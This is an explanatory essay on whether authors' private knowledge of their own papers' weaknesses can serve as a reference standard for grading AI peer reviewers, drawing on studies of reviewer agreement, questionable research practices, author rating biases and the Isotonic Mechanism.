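# Using authors' knowledge of their own papers to grade AI research reviewers

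## The proposal and the terms it needs

In peer review, specialists read and criticise a research paper before a journal or conference publishes it. At the big machine learning conferences, a paper typically gets three to five reviewers, who each write a report on its strengths and weaknesses and give it a score. The authors answer in a rebuttal, a senior reviewer called an area chair weighs the reports against the answers, and the organisers accept or reject the paper. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to automate nearly all of these stages. The pressure to automate comes from the number of submissions. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received 4,955 in 2023 and 19,809 in 2026, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026).

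An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a research paper and writes criticisms of it. The simplest kind is a single request to a model with the paper attached. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, which the AAAI conference ran on 22,977 papers in the autumn of 2025. The system converts the PDF to text, then examines the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, each in a separate stage. The model can run Python code to try out calculations when examining evaluations and correctness, and can search the web for earlier work when examining significance. The system then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and mismatches with the paper, and revises it. The final review contains a summary, a list of strengths and a list of weaknesses, but no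 score or recommendation.

A criticism is one objection to one aspect of a paper, and a review contains several. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms. One of the papers presented a faster way to simulate molecules. A human referee wanted a comparison with an established simulation method. An AI reviewer examined the paper's code and objected that the central equation solver had no safeguard for a case where it can break down. Either objection could be right or wrong regardless of the rest of the review.

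### Why a reviewer is hard to grade

A paper's ground truth is the set of weaknesses it has, whether or not anyone knows about them. Nobody has a list of these weaknesses for a new paper, so anyone who wants to grade a reviewer has to use a substitute, called a reference standard. The reference standard is the source of answers the grader marks the reviewer against, and it may contain errors.

AI reviewers have usually been graded against human reviewers' verdicts, which are an unreliable standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues recount that each time, one committee rejected about half the papers the other had accepted.

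A steadier verdict would not help much, because two reviewers can both give a paper four out of ten, one for a broken proof and the other for a missing experiment that is in fact in the appendix. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, ran four AI review systems on 48 papers about AI safety, half of them accepted and half rejected. On such a set, a system that rejects everything is right half the time. One system, running on Claude Opus in early 2026, came close to doing that. It raised 44% of the concerns that the official process had recorded about the rejected papers, yet Jin's procedure read its reviews as favourable for fewer than 3% of the accepted ones. (The system gives no verdict of its own and the procedure defaulted to "reject" in doubtful cases, so the 3% is rough.)

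Human reviewers' criticisms are far from a complete list, which limits the obvious next step of comparing AI criticisms with them one by one. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raises only about a quarter of the first reviewer's criticisms. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers at ICLR and found that the models complained more often about missing comparisons with other methods, while the humans complained more often about computing costs. And when Jin had people check a sample of AI criticisms that matched nothing in the official record, many turned out to be legitimate. Human reviews therefore can't show whether an AI criticism that no human made is mistaken or is a valid point the humans missed.

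Researchers can also use other stand-ins. One is a planted flaw, an error put into a paper on purpose, so that whoever put it there knows the answer. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system this way. Researchers can also ask an outside expert, a specialist in the paper's subject who is not one of its authors, or another AI model. The choice of judge is central to a current dispute. In late October, King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat strong human ones on every measure they could construct. Three days later, Li (2026) objected in *Is AI review better than human review?* that ChatGPT had done part of the judging, and that the former editors who did the rest had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. Li also thought that looking for planted errors had little in common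 with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. Of the roughly 20 evaluations Li found, only a handful used authors or peer reviewers as judges.

### The proposal, on an invented paper

The proposal is to let the authors supply the reference standard. Authors have privileged knowledge, meaning knowledge about their work that a reader cannot get from the paper. For example, they know which runs failed and were left out of the tables, or which proof steps nobody in the group has rechecked since the first draft.

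Conferences have already tried to use this knowledge for a different purpose. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), Weijie Su introduced the Isotonic Mechanism, in which an author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst and the conference adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit the ranking. The method assumes that authors know how good their own submissions are, as *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) makes explicit. Grading a reviewer's criticisms requires knowing what a paper's weaknesses are, whereas a ranking only shows which of two papers its author thinks is weaker.

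Suppose a paper has ten real weaknesses and an AI reviewer raises eight criticisms. Four of the criticisms each identify a different real weakness, and the other four rest on misreadings. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that identify real weaknesses, and recall is the share of a paper's real weaknesses that the reviewer finds.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{4}{8} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%$$

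When a reviewer has low precision, authors spend time answering unfounded complaints. Low recall harms people who later rely on the paper, because the reviewer has missed some of its problems.

A reviewer can easily do well on precision or recall alone. One that made a single safe criticism would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. One that listed every complaint imaginable might find all ten weaknesses, but among so many other complaints that its precision would be very low. Jayaram and colleagues calculate that if a model lists ten possible problems per run and has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a critical one, someone must read about a hundred items from ten runs to find one critical problem.

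For this reason, *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trains its AI reviewer on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. The invented paper's F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 44%. *PaperCritic*'s definitions of precision and recall differ slightly from those above. A criticism counts toward precision only if it is correct and raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim or its central evidence. For recall, each weakness counts once, however many criticisms identify it. If two of the four real criticisms had made the same point, recall on the invented paper would fall to 3/10 while precision stayed at 4/8.

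All these figures depend on someone being able to see the ground truth. A grader who has only the authors' word for it may calculate different figures for the same review.

### Three ways to use the authors

The simplest method is the author rating, which is an author's judgment of a review or criticism of their own paper after reading it. In *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 13 authors, most of them PhD students, went through AI criticisms of their own papers one at a time and marked whether each was valid and what they would do about it. These ratings bear directly on precision. They can also give credit for a criticism that taught the author something, which is impossible with a list drawn up in advance.

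They give almost no information about recall. The invented paper's authors would see the reviewer's eight criticisms, but nothing would prompt them to think of the six weaknesses it missed. They would also have read the review before judging it, so they might agree with a criticism because it is worded confidently, or reject one because it demands a month of extra experiments. Li concedes that authors may favour whichever review asks less of them, but thinks a long review that misses the core scientific issues is a far worse problem.

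A sealed list of weaknesses, which authors write before they see any review, avoids that influence. It also provides a denominator for recall, which ratings lack. If the invented paper's authors knew all ten weaknesses and wrote them down, a grader could calculate the 4/10 exactly. But when a criticism matches nothing on the list, the grader cannot tell from the list alone whether the reviewer was wrong or the authors had overlooked something.

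The limitations section already in many papers is a poor substitute. According to *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), authors often underreport or play down their limitations, and sometimes give generic or minor ones while avoiding deeper flaws, partly for fear of rejection. An AI reviewer could also copy that section.

The remaining option is to ignore what authors say when asked and instead treat a later revision, correction or withdrawal as an admission. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT this way in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They collected errors from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers post anonymous objections to published work, and kept only those that the papers' authors had acknowledged. That left 91 errors in 83 papers, of which 59 had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

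Admissions like these are about the best available evidence that a flaw is real, since authors gain little by retracting a sound paper. They can be used to measure recall, but only for errors that somebody caught and the authors then admitted. They are much less useful for measuring precision. Son and colleagues counted every criticism outside their list as false, reasoning that unlisted real errors were very unlikely. That is a strong assumption when most of the papers have exactly one listed error.

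Smaller acts are more common but harder to interpret. Mun and colleagues took the rebuttals to reviews of some 19,000 ICLR papers and had a language model label each criticism. A criticism was valid if the authors agreed with it, and successful if they also promised a revision or deferred the matter to future work. Ryu and colleagues regard such replies as noisy labels, and authors do have a motive to placate reviewers who help decide whether their paper is accepted. Private feedback removes that motive. Before the ICML deadline in January 2026, Google gave authors reviews that no conference reviewer saw, written by its Paper Assistant Tool, which then ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Jayaram and colleagues report that 31% of the authors who answered a survey had run new experiments as a result. Running an experiment takes more effort than promising a revision, but it still shows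 only that the authors thought the suggestion was worth pursuing, which is possible even if the paper was sound without it.

### Four premises

Set out as an argument, the proposal concludes that authors' knowledge can show how good an AI reviewer is. It needs four premises:

1. Authors know most of the weaknesses that matter.
2. They will report them truthfully.
3. Graders can reliably match a reviewer's criticisms to what the authors report.
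4. A reviewer's score on such papers predicts how it does where nobody knows the answer.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, find it appealing to think that authors hold substantial private knowledge about their submissions, but add that authors have a stake in the outcome and may not share what they know credibly. The three uses of authors depend on honesty to different degrees. A sealed list depends on it entirely, while a retraction depends on it less because the author loses something by retracting.

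On a list of ten entries, accepting or rejecting a single match shifts recall by ten percentage points, so the rule for matching can change a score substantially. Suppose the authors list the weakness "we tested the method only on small models" and the AI reviewer writes that the experiments are too narrow. Ryu and colleagues would reject the match because they require essentially the same objection, at least as specific as the entry on the list. Jin counts both exact matches, where fixing one problem would fix the other, and partial matches, where the two share an issue but differ in scope.

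Scores on SPOT can depend heavily on which errors are included and how answers are graded. In May 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. In June 2026 Jayaram and colleagues reported 55.2% for a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89.7% for their Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Better models account for some of the rise. But the newer test covered only 29 errors, all in equations or proofs, and its grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas Son and colleagues had also required the model to name the right location.

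Language models now do most of the matching, and they do it fairly well. Mun and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's decisions on pairs of human and AI criticisms with those of human annotators and got an F1 of 0.906. But these were matches to written reviews, and authors' notes to themselves may be terser and harder to match.

The premise about prediction matters most in practice, because people grade a reviewer to decide how far to trust it on a paper whose flaws nobody has found. The weaknesses that authors know about could be unusually easy to spot, if authors word the surrounding claims carefully or leave out a table that readers would expect. They could also be unusually hard to spot, if the only trace is a failed run on somebody's hard disk. In that case, an AI reviewer might miss most of the weaknesses the authors wrote down and still be very good at catching a slip in a proof that they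 had never noticed.

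## What authors know about the weaknesses of their own papers

Without a complete list of a paper's weaknesses, nobody can measure what share of the important ones its authors know about. The available evidence on whether authors know most of them is indirect, and comes from surveys, interviews and public confessions, many of them in medicine and psychology. It covers weaknesses that authors know about and disclose in the paper, weaknesses they know about but leave out, and weaknesses they don't know about.

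### An example of each class

Psychologists have supplied examples of all three. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited researchers to explain publicly why they no longer trusted the central result of a paper they had published. The project accepted only cases in which the researcher mainly blamed theoretical or methodological problems with the study and took responsibility for the errors. It received 13 statements.

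Richard Lucas wrote about a 2001 paper he co-wrote on whether extraverts especially enjoy social situations or simply respond more to pleasant ones. Lucas and a co-author had excluded two participants whose answers strongly affected the results. The paper reported the analysis with and without these two people, and the results did not support the hypothesis when they were included. A careful reader could therefore find this weakness without inside knowledge.

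Stefan Schmukle's statement concerns a 2007 paper, which reported that the ratio between the lengths of men's index and ring fingers correlated with a reaction-time measure of how the men saw their own gender. The researchers had two versions of the reaction-time test, one with pictures and one with words, and two ways of measuring fingers. Only one of the four combinations gave a statistically significant correlation, and the paper reported only that one.

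Christopher Chabris described an experiment that was dropped from a 1992 paper on chess masters. It was the first of two in the original manuscript, and its result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The authors agreed to remove it when asked during review, so readers of the published paper could not know it had existed.

Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann missed a confound, meaning a third factor that accounts for an apparent effect, in their 2013 paper on German surnames. In more than 200,000 observations, they found that people with noble-sounding names such as Kaiser ("emperor") were managers more often than people called Koch ("cook"). They adjusted for how common each name was, but assumed a straight-line relationship. Another researcher, Uri Simonsohn, reanalysed an expanded version of the data and found that the relationship was curved. A better analysis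 showed no difference between noble and ordinary names. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had access to their data, but that was not enough to reveal the problem.

Authors can be partly aware of a weakness, as when they know they haven't run a test but don't know what it would show. *REAL ML* (2022) presents a tool that helps machine learning researchers write about limitations, developed with the help of 30 researchers. One of them had evaluated a model only on Western music and knew that this restricted what the paper could claim, but didn't know whether the model would fail on other music. Several participants thought that authors should state such gaps, while others objected that speculative warnings could discourage useful work. Two honest authors could therefore write lists of very different lengths about the same paper.

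Authors can also know a fact without seeing it as a weakness. Schmukle had all four correlations, but at the time thought that pictures suited the test better than words and that the scanned finger measurements were more reliable, so reporting only that combination seemed reasonable. Schmukle later concluded that the result was probably a false positive, because the analysis should have allowed for the number of combinations tried. Schmukle might well have left this weakness off a sealed list requested when the paper was submitted.

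When a reviewer asked for about ten more analyses, Chabris and a co-author refused, arguing that so many analyses of the same data would invalidate the statistics. Yet they had already tried several rules for discarding outliers and had chosen an uncommon one that favoured their hypothesis.

Rohrer and colleagues point out that authors have special access to how they produced their findings but no special authority over what the findings mean. A sealed list with only the question "what is wrong with this paper?" relies on the authors' judgment as well as their access. Questions such as "which experiments did you run and leave out?" and "which other analyses did you try?" rely much more on access alone, and Schmukle could have answered them accurately in 2007.

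### How much authors leave out

*The hidden research paper* (Horton, 2002) provides the most direct evidence that authors know of weaknesses they leave out of their papers. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, selected ten research articles from the journal and sent the 54 listed contributors six questions on topics such as the study's key findings, strengths and weaknesses. Thirty-six (67%) replied, and Horton compared their answers with each other and with the published articles. Contributors often admitted important weaknesses that the articles did not mention.

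Horton asked contributors directly about the weaknesses of their own studies, which is close to what a sealed list would require. But "often" is imprecise, and ten hand-picked medical articles cannot show how common the omissions are. The contributors also replied after peer review and publication, so some of the weaknesses they named may have come from a referee.

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 researchers anonymously, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. When those respondents described the case for which they felt most responsible, the most common reason they gave for losing confidence was a questionable research practice of their own, such as selective reporting (52%). The loss of confidence was public in only 17% of cases. The team recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, partly in groups interested in research methods,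 so the 44% may not hold for scientists in general.

The survey also measures what researchers came to believe, sometimes years after publication, rather than what they would have written down on the day they submitted the paper. Of those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough to go public. Much of what authors know about their papers' weaknesses may be suspicion of this kind, and a grader would have to decide whether a suspicion belongs on the list.

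A much larger survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), asked about omissions directly. In it, 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands rated how often they had done various things in the previous three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). With answers of 5 or above counted as frequent, 17.0% reported frequently failing to include enough of their studies' flaws and limitations in their publications. Another question found that 17.5% frequently left valid negative studies unsubmitted, rising to 25.3% in the natural and engineering sciences.

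Another 14.5% admitted that they frequently kept inadequate notes of the research process. Authors can't report a failed run that they never recorded and have since forgotten. Asking for a sealed list at submission, while the work is fresh, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

These percentages are shares of researchers, so they don't show what share of weaknesses papers omit. They are also uncertain, because only about 21% of those invited replied at the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a rate, and people may understate their own bad habits even in an anonymous survey. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, a cross-national study of questionable research practices, describes earlier findings on their prevalence as contested. The dispute is about how common the behaviour is. It is hard to doubt that it happens, since thousands of researchers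 have described doing it themselves.

There is less evidence from machine learning, but it is consistent. In the interviews for *REAL ML*, one researcher described disclosing only a few limitations per paper despite knowing of others. Another had left out limitations they considered important because of the possible effects on society. More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would lead to rejection.

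Authors could add most to a reference standard by reporting undisclosed weaknesses, because other graders have trouble finding them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several current AI models and two commercial review tools. Together the systems caught 93 of the errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Litvak knew what was missing only from having removed it. In a real paper, usually only the authors know what has been left out.

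### How well authors judge their own papers

An author who knows about a failed run can still misjudge the paper as a whole. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed authors who submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2021, shortly after the submission deadline (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). They told authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in recent years, and asked for the probability that each paper would be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

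Authors who are overconfident about acceptance may still know their papers' weaknesses. An author might know of three serious problems and expect the reviewers to miss them. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that authors may also have exaggerated their chances in case their answers leaked. Authors answered for only 26.7% of the possible author-paper pairs.

The same data are more encouraging for the proposal where authors were pessimistic. When they gave their paper a 35% chance of acceptance or less, their predictions matched the actual acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, their predictions had no relation to the outcomes. If the same holds for specific weaknesses, a grader should take an author's admission of a problem seriously and read little into an author's failure to mention one. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the survey listed weaknesses.

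After the first reviews arrived, the researchers asked authors whether their view of their paper's contribution had changed. About half of the responses reported a change, and more than 30% reported a more favourable view, even among papers that the conference later rejected. So at most about a fifth reported a less favourable view. Perhaps the reviews rarely raised serious problems that the authors hadn't already considered, or perhaps authors are hard to persuade. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and its response rate was only 12.3%.

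Authors judge their own papers better when they compare them with each other. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed up the ranking experiment at the ICML conference in 2023, in which 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions by quality. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors had ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they had ranked last. The rankings also predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Among accepted papers, authors' highest-ranked papers averaged 27.4 citations and their lowest-ranked 13.8, a statistically significant difference. Sorting the same authors' papers by reviewers' final scores gave averages of 25.6 and 17.6, and that difference was not significant.

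Authors may promote their favourite papers harder, which could explain part of the gap, although the gap remained when Su and colleagues controlled for self-citations and for how early a preprint appeared. Citations are a poor measure of correctness, because a paper with a broken proof can still be cited hundreds of times. The experiment is good evidence that authors know something about their papers that reviewers don't, but that knowledge could be mostly about a paper's promise rather than its weaknesses.

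### Which author to ask

Machine learning papers usually have several authors, and they don't all know the same things. Rastogi and colleagues found that when co-authors each ranked the same two joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Authors disagreed with the conference's decisions about as often (34%). Co-authors might agree on a paper's weaknesses and differ only about how much they matter, but Horton also found frequent disagreement within teams about the importance and implications of their findings.

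Part of the explanation is that authors do different jobs. Christine Laine and colleagues, in the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts*, examined what authors said they had contributed to 206 papers in two medical journals. They found that 90% of first authors said they had worked on analysing or interpreting the data, compared with 68% of second authors and 48% of third authors. A third author who had no part in the analysis may not know that an alternative analysis failed.

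Asking only the first author, though simpler, could miss the most critical opinions. In an early analysis that Horton presented to the Peer Review Congress, contributors who had done less of the writing were more critical of their study's design, and their criticisms did not appear in the published article. The analysis had complete answers from only five teams, and Horton did not repeat the claim in the summary of the full study, so it is at most a reason to be cautious about relying on the first author alone.

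Seniority makes it harder to choose which author to ask. Junior researchers in the *REAL ML* interviews had considerably more trouble recognising limitations than senior ones, partly because so few papers discuss them openly. Two participants said their advisers had told them they were listing too many. In the Dutch survey, 21.2% of PhD candidates and other junior researchers frequently left out flaws and limitations, compared with 13.7% of associate and full professors. In a typical machine learning group, the student who ran the experiments knows which ones failed, but the supervisor can better judge what the failures mean for the paper's claims.

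The choice can change a reviewer's score considerably. The invented paper has ten real weaknesses, A to J. The student lists A, B, C, D and E, and the supervisor lists D, E, F and G. Neither knows about H, I or J. The AI reviewer finds A, B, D and H, so its true recall is 40%.

| Reference standard | Weaknesses listed | Found by the reviewer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's list | 5 | 3 (A, B, D) | 60% |
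| Supervisor's list | 4 | 1 (D) | 25% |
| Both lists combined | 7 | 3 (A, B, D) | 43% |
| Ground truth | 10 | 4 (A, B, D, H) | 40% |

Asking every author separately and combining their lists is the safest option, because it captures weaknesses that only one author knows about. However, the combined list also includes every author's mistakes, and making it takes more of everyone's time. Authors should write their lists without consulting each other, because otherwise the supervisor's opinion may determine what the student writes.

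### Weaknesses the authors have missed

Even a combined list leaves out H, I and J, and AI reviewers now regularly find weaknesses of this kind. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool, then running on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to authors before two conference deadlines. Jayaram and colleagues asked them whether the tool had found significant errors in theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. In the November 2025 pilot at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 11.6% of 124 respondents said yes. At ICML in January 2026, 35.4% of 733 respondents said yes. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight pages of new or changed technical content to fix.

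These figures come from volunteers. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and fewer than 900 people answered. Some ICML authors probably knew that they had never checked a proof properly, even if they didn't know it was wrong. The tool also made mistakes, including claims that a valid argument was incorrect. Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of the ICML respondents considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. But authors who spend hours repairing a proof days before a deadline are unlikely to have known about the error and left it in.

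Published papers also contain errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.7 apparent mistakes per paper. They then chose 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantial mistake, and reviewed all 316 of its objections to them by hand. They confirmed 263, and judged that 86 of these could affect a result or mislead a reader. One paper reported a dataset of 30 million pairs that actually had about 0.3 million.

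Bianchi and colleagues did not ask the papers' authors whether they already knew about the mistakes. But authors have little to gain from leaving a wrong formula or a false dataset size in a paper, so they probably did not know about most of them. Most of the mistakes were minor, so the study is weaker evidence about errors that would change a paper's conclusions.

Authors know a good deal that they don't publish, but the evidence doesn't show that they know most of the weaknesses that matter. An author's sealed list of weaknesses can include both the ones disclosed in the paper and the ones held back. The undisclosed ones are more useful for grading an AI reviewer, because it can read the others in the paper. The list can't include weaknesses that the author doesn't know about.

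That gap matters more as AI reviewers improve, because reviewers much worse than authors at finding problems would seldom find any that the authors had missed. Suppose a second AI reviewer reads the invented paper and finds D, H, I and J. Its true recall is 40%, the same as the first reviewer's. Against the authors' combined list, however, its recall is one in seven, or 14%, while the first reviewer's is 43%. A grader who treated unlisted criticisms as false would also count H, I and J as mistakes. The authors need the second reviewer more, because it tells them about three problems they hadn't noticed, but it scores far lower against their list.

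Author ratings can still account for some errors that authors overlooked. Authors can often confirm an error once somebody points it out, because they have the code, the data and the details of the proof. Julia Strand, another contributor to the Loss-of-Confidence Project, was trying to extend a published experiment when she discovered that a timer had added a delay in one condition. Because she had the original data, she could correct for the delay and publish the right results. But if the authors and the AI reviewer both miss a flaw, it stays hidden until an outsider finds it, as Simonsohn did with the German surnames.

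## Whether authors report those weaknesses truthfully

Authors can give wrong answers about their papers without lying. Some will hide a problem to protect a paper, while others will sincerely believe that a hostile review is a bad one. If a grader removes every reward for lying, authors will stop hiding problems but may still misjudge hostile reviews.

Most of the evidence is about how authors rate reviews. Their ratings can depend on how favourable a review is to the paper, how long the review is, and how much work it would require from them.

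### Favourable verdicts

*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a favourable verdict at NeurIPS 2022. Its 7,740 volunteers, including 3,429 authors, completed 24,638 evaluations of the conference's reviews, rating each review's overall quality from 1 to 7. By then, authors had read the reviews of their own papers but did not yet know the final decisions.

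Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance. Several older surveys, including one by Weber and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2002, had found the same pattern but could not rule out that the favourable reviews were better. Goldberg and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of reviews that the same author had rated on the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews had to be of similar length. At least two non-authors also had to have rated each review, and their average ratings for the two reviews had to be within a point of each other.

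This left 418 pairs. Authors preferred the favourable review 82% of the time, counting ties as half, and rated it 1.41 points higher on average. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that splits each rating into the quality of the review, the leniency of the evaluator and random variation. Review quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points in that model, so recommending acceptance raised a review's rating by nearly two standard deviations of quality.

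Asking narrower questions did not help much. On a five-point scale, authors rated favourable reviews 1.12 points higher for understanding the paper and 1.28 points higher for supporting their claims.

A more charitable explanation is that authors may recognise when a negative review rests on a misreading, even if nobody else can. The comparison uses other people's ratings as the measure of a review's true quality, but the reason for asking authors is that they know things other people don't. This could well explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because authors as overconfident as those in the 2021 NeurIPS survey will think many sound rejections are mistaken.

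Authors in the 2022 study also had nothing to gain, because their answers affected neither their papers nor their reviewers. The bias seems mostly sincere, so promising authors that their ratings have no consequences would not remove it.

Some AI reviewers, including the one AAAI used, do not recommend acceptance or rejection. This removes the most obvious cue to how favorable a review is, although an author can still tell a list of fatal problems from a list of small ones. It also complicates comparisons with human reviewers. An author may prefer an AI review to a human review that recommends rejection partly out of relief that the AI review gives no verdict.

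Ratings are noisy as well as biased. When two evaluators in the NeurIPS study rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Authors also varied more in leniency than other evaluators. The model's estimates attribute about 31% of the variation in authors' ratings to the quality of the review, compared with about 34% for other evaluators, so authors' ratings reflect quality only slightly less. Averaging over many authors reduces the noise, but not a bias that most of them share.

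### Length

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test how a review's length affects its rating. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding substance, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. Padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should.

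None of these 458 people had written the papers, because the researchers excluded authors, who had already seen the original reviews. An author would probably notice that a paragraph of the review was the paper's own abstract, so the effect on authors could be much smaller. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey at the 2012 CVPR conference in which authors rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful, but those reviews may actually have been more helpful.

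A long AI review may also differ from a padded human one because it often contains more criticisms, all of which authors have to read and perhaps answer. Li points out that authors in the AAAI trial named excessive verbosity among the main faults of the AI reviews. Length could therefore raise or lower an author's rating, depending on what the extra text contains.

### Workload

Li, a biologist, wrote mainly about this burden in posts in October 2026. After Li's first post about AI review, on 27 October, many people replied that AI reviews were better than the average human one. Li answered four days later that in the usual journal process, authors have to respond to every comment, whether a person or a model wrote it. Li had seen an AI reviewer produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Li was much less worried about AI reviews that authors can ignore.

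Li concluded that AI review is generally not better than human review when authors or reviewers are the judges. Li answered the objection that authors will choose the less demanding review by saying that missing the core scientific issues is far worse.

That is a reasonable view of what makes a review bad, but it doesn't answer the objection. If authors prefer a short human review to a long AI one, we can't tell from that preference alone whether the human found the core problem or merely asked for fewer experiments. A criticism that would take a month to address may also be the most important one in the review.

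There is no good estimate of how large this bias is. Goldberg and colleagues matched their pairs by length, not by how much work each review demanded. A review that recommends rejection probably asks for more changes, so the 1.41-point gap may partly reflect resentment of the extra work. The effect should also be stronger when authors have to reply. AAAI did not require authors to answer its AI reviews point by point, and Li found no study of AI reviews in a realistic journal process that requires such answers.

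A grader can reduce the problem by asking first whether a criticism is correct, and only then how much work it would take to address. Mun and colleagues similarly asked authors to mark validity and intended action separately. Judging one criticism at a time also makes it harder for an author to mark down a sound point because it came with 29 others.

### How the isotonic mechanism works

A sealed list avoids all three influences, but authors can still leave out weaknesses they would rather not admit, and a grader usually can't detect the omission. A rule that makes honesty the author's best choice would help.

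Weijie Su's Isotonic Mechanism is such a rule, though for rankings of papers instead of lists of weaknesses. It has three steps:

1. Before any reviews arrive, an author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst.
2. Reviewers score the papers, and the conference averages the scores for each one.
3. The conference replaces these averages with the nearest set of scores that respects the author's ranking.

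"Nearest" means the smallest total of squared changes. If $y_i$ is the average score of paper $i$ and $r_i$ its adjusted score, the conference chooses the adjusted scores that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2$$

while giving no paper a higher score than one that the author ranked above it.

Suppose papers A, B and C have average scores of 6, 7 and 4, and the author ranked A above B and B above C. C is already in the right place, but A has a lower score than B. The conference could raise A to 7 or lower B to 6, and either would give a squared change of 1. Raising A and lowering B by half a point each gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the smallest possible total. The adjusted scores are therefore 6.5, 6.5 and 4.

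The scores add up to 17 both before and after the adjustment. This discourages exaggeration, because an author can use the ranking to raise one paper's score only by lowering another's.

### When honesty is the best choice

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that ranking their papers honestly gives an author the best result on average under certain conditions. The author must know the true order of the papers and rank them before seeing any scores. Random errors in the scores must follow the same pattern for every paper. The author's total benefit must be the sum of the benefits from each paper, and each paper's benefit must be convex, meaning that it grows at a constant or increasing rate as the score rises.

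The last condition matters most in practice. Suppose an author has two papers, A and B, and A is better. Three times out of four, reviewers give A a 7 and B a 6, and otherwise they give the reverse. Whenever the scores contradict the author's ranking, the conference adjusts both to 6.5. This happens a quarter of the time if the author ranks the papers honestly, and three quarters of the time if the author ranks B first.

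| Author's ranking | Expected number of papers scoring 7 | Expected number scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A above B (honest) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| B above A (dishonest) | 0.25 | 1.75 |

If the author wants an award that requires a 7, an honest ranking triples the chance of getting it. But if the conference accepts every paper with at least 6.5, the dishonest ranking gets more papers accepted, because it can move half a point from paper A to paper B and A is still accepted. The benefit is not convex here, since going from 6 to 6.5 gets a paper accepted and a further half point adds no benefit.

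Su defends the convexity assumption with examples from the top of the scale, where a best paper award helps a paper far more than an ordinary talk does, and a talk helps only slightly more than a poster. For this reason, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) apply the method to awards in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*. When authors are asked only about their best paper, the method doesn't need convexity, only that a higher score never makes the author worse off. The convexity assumption is much less plausible at the acceptance threshold. Few conferences accept papers strictly by average score, but scores still heavily influence the decision.

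Authors may also have motives that have little to do with scores. Su and colleagues discuss several in their reply to critics. An author may favour papers on which they are first author, or a paper by a student who is about to graduate. A professor could use the ranking to decide which member of the lab gets a publication.

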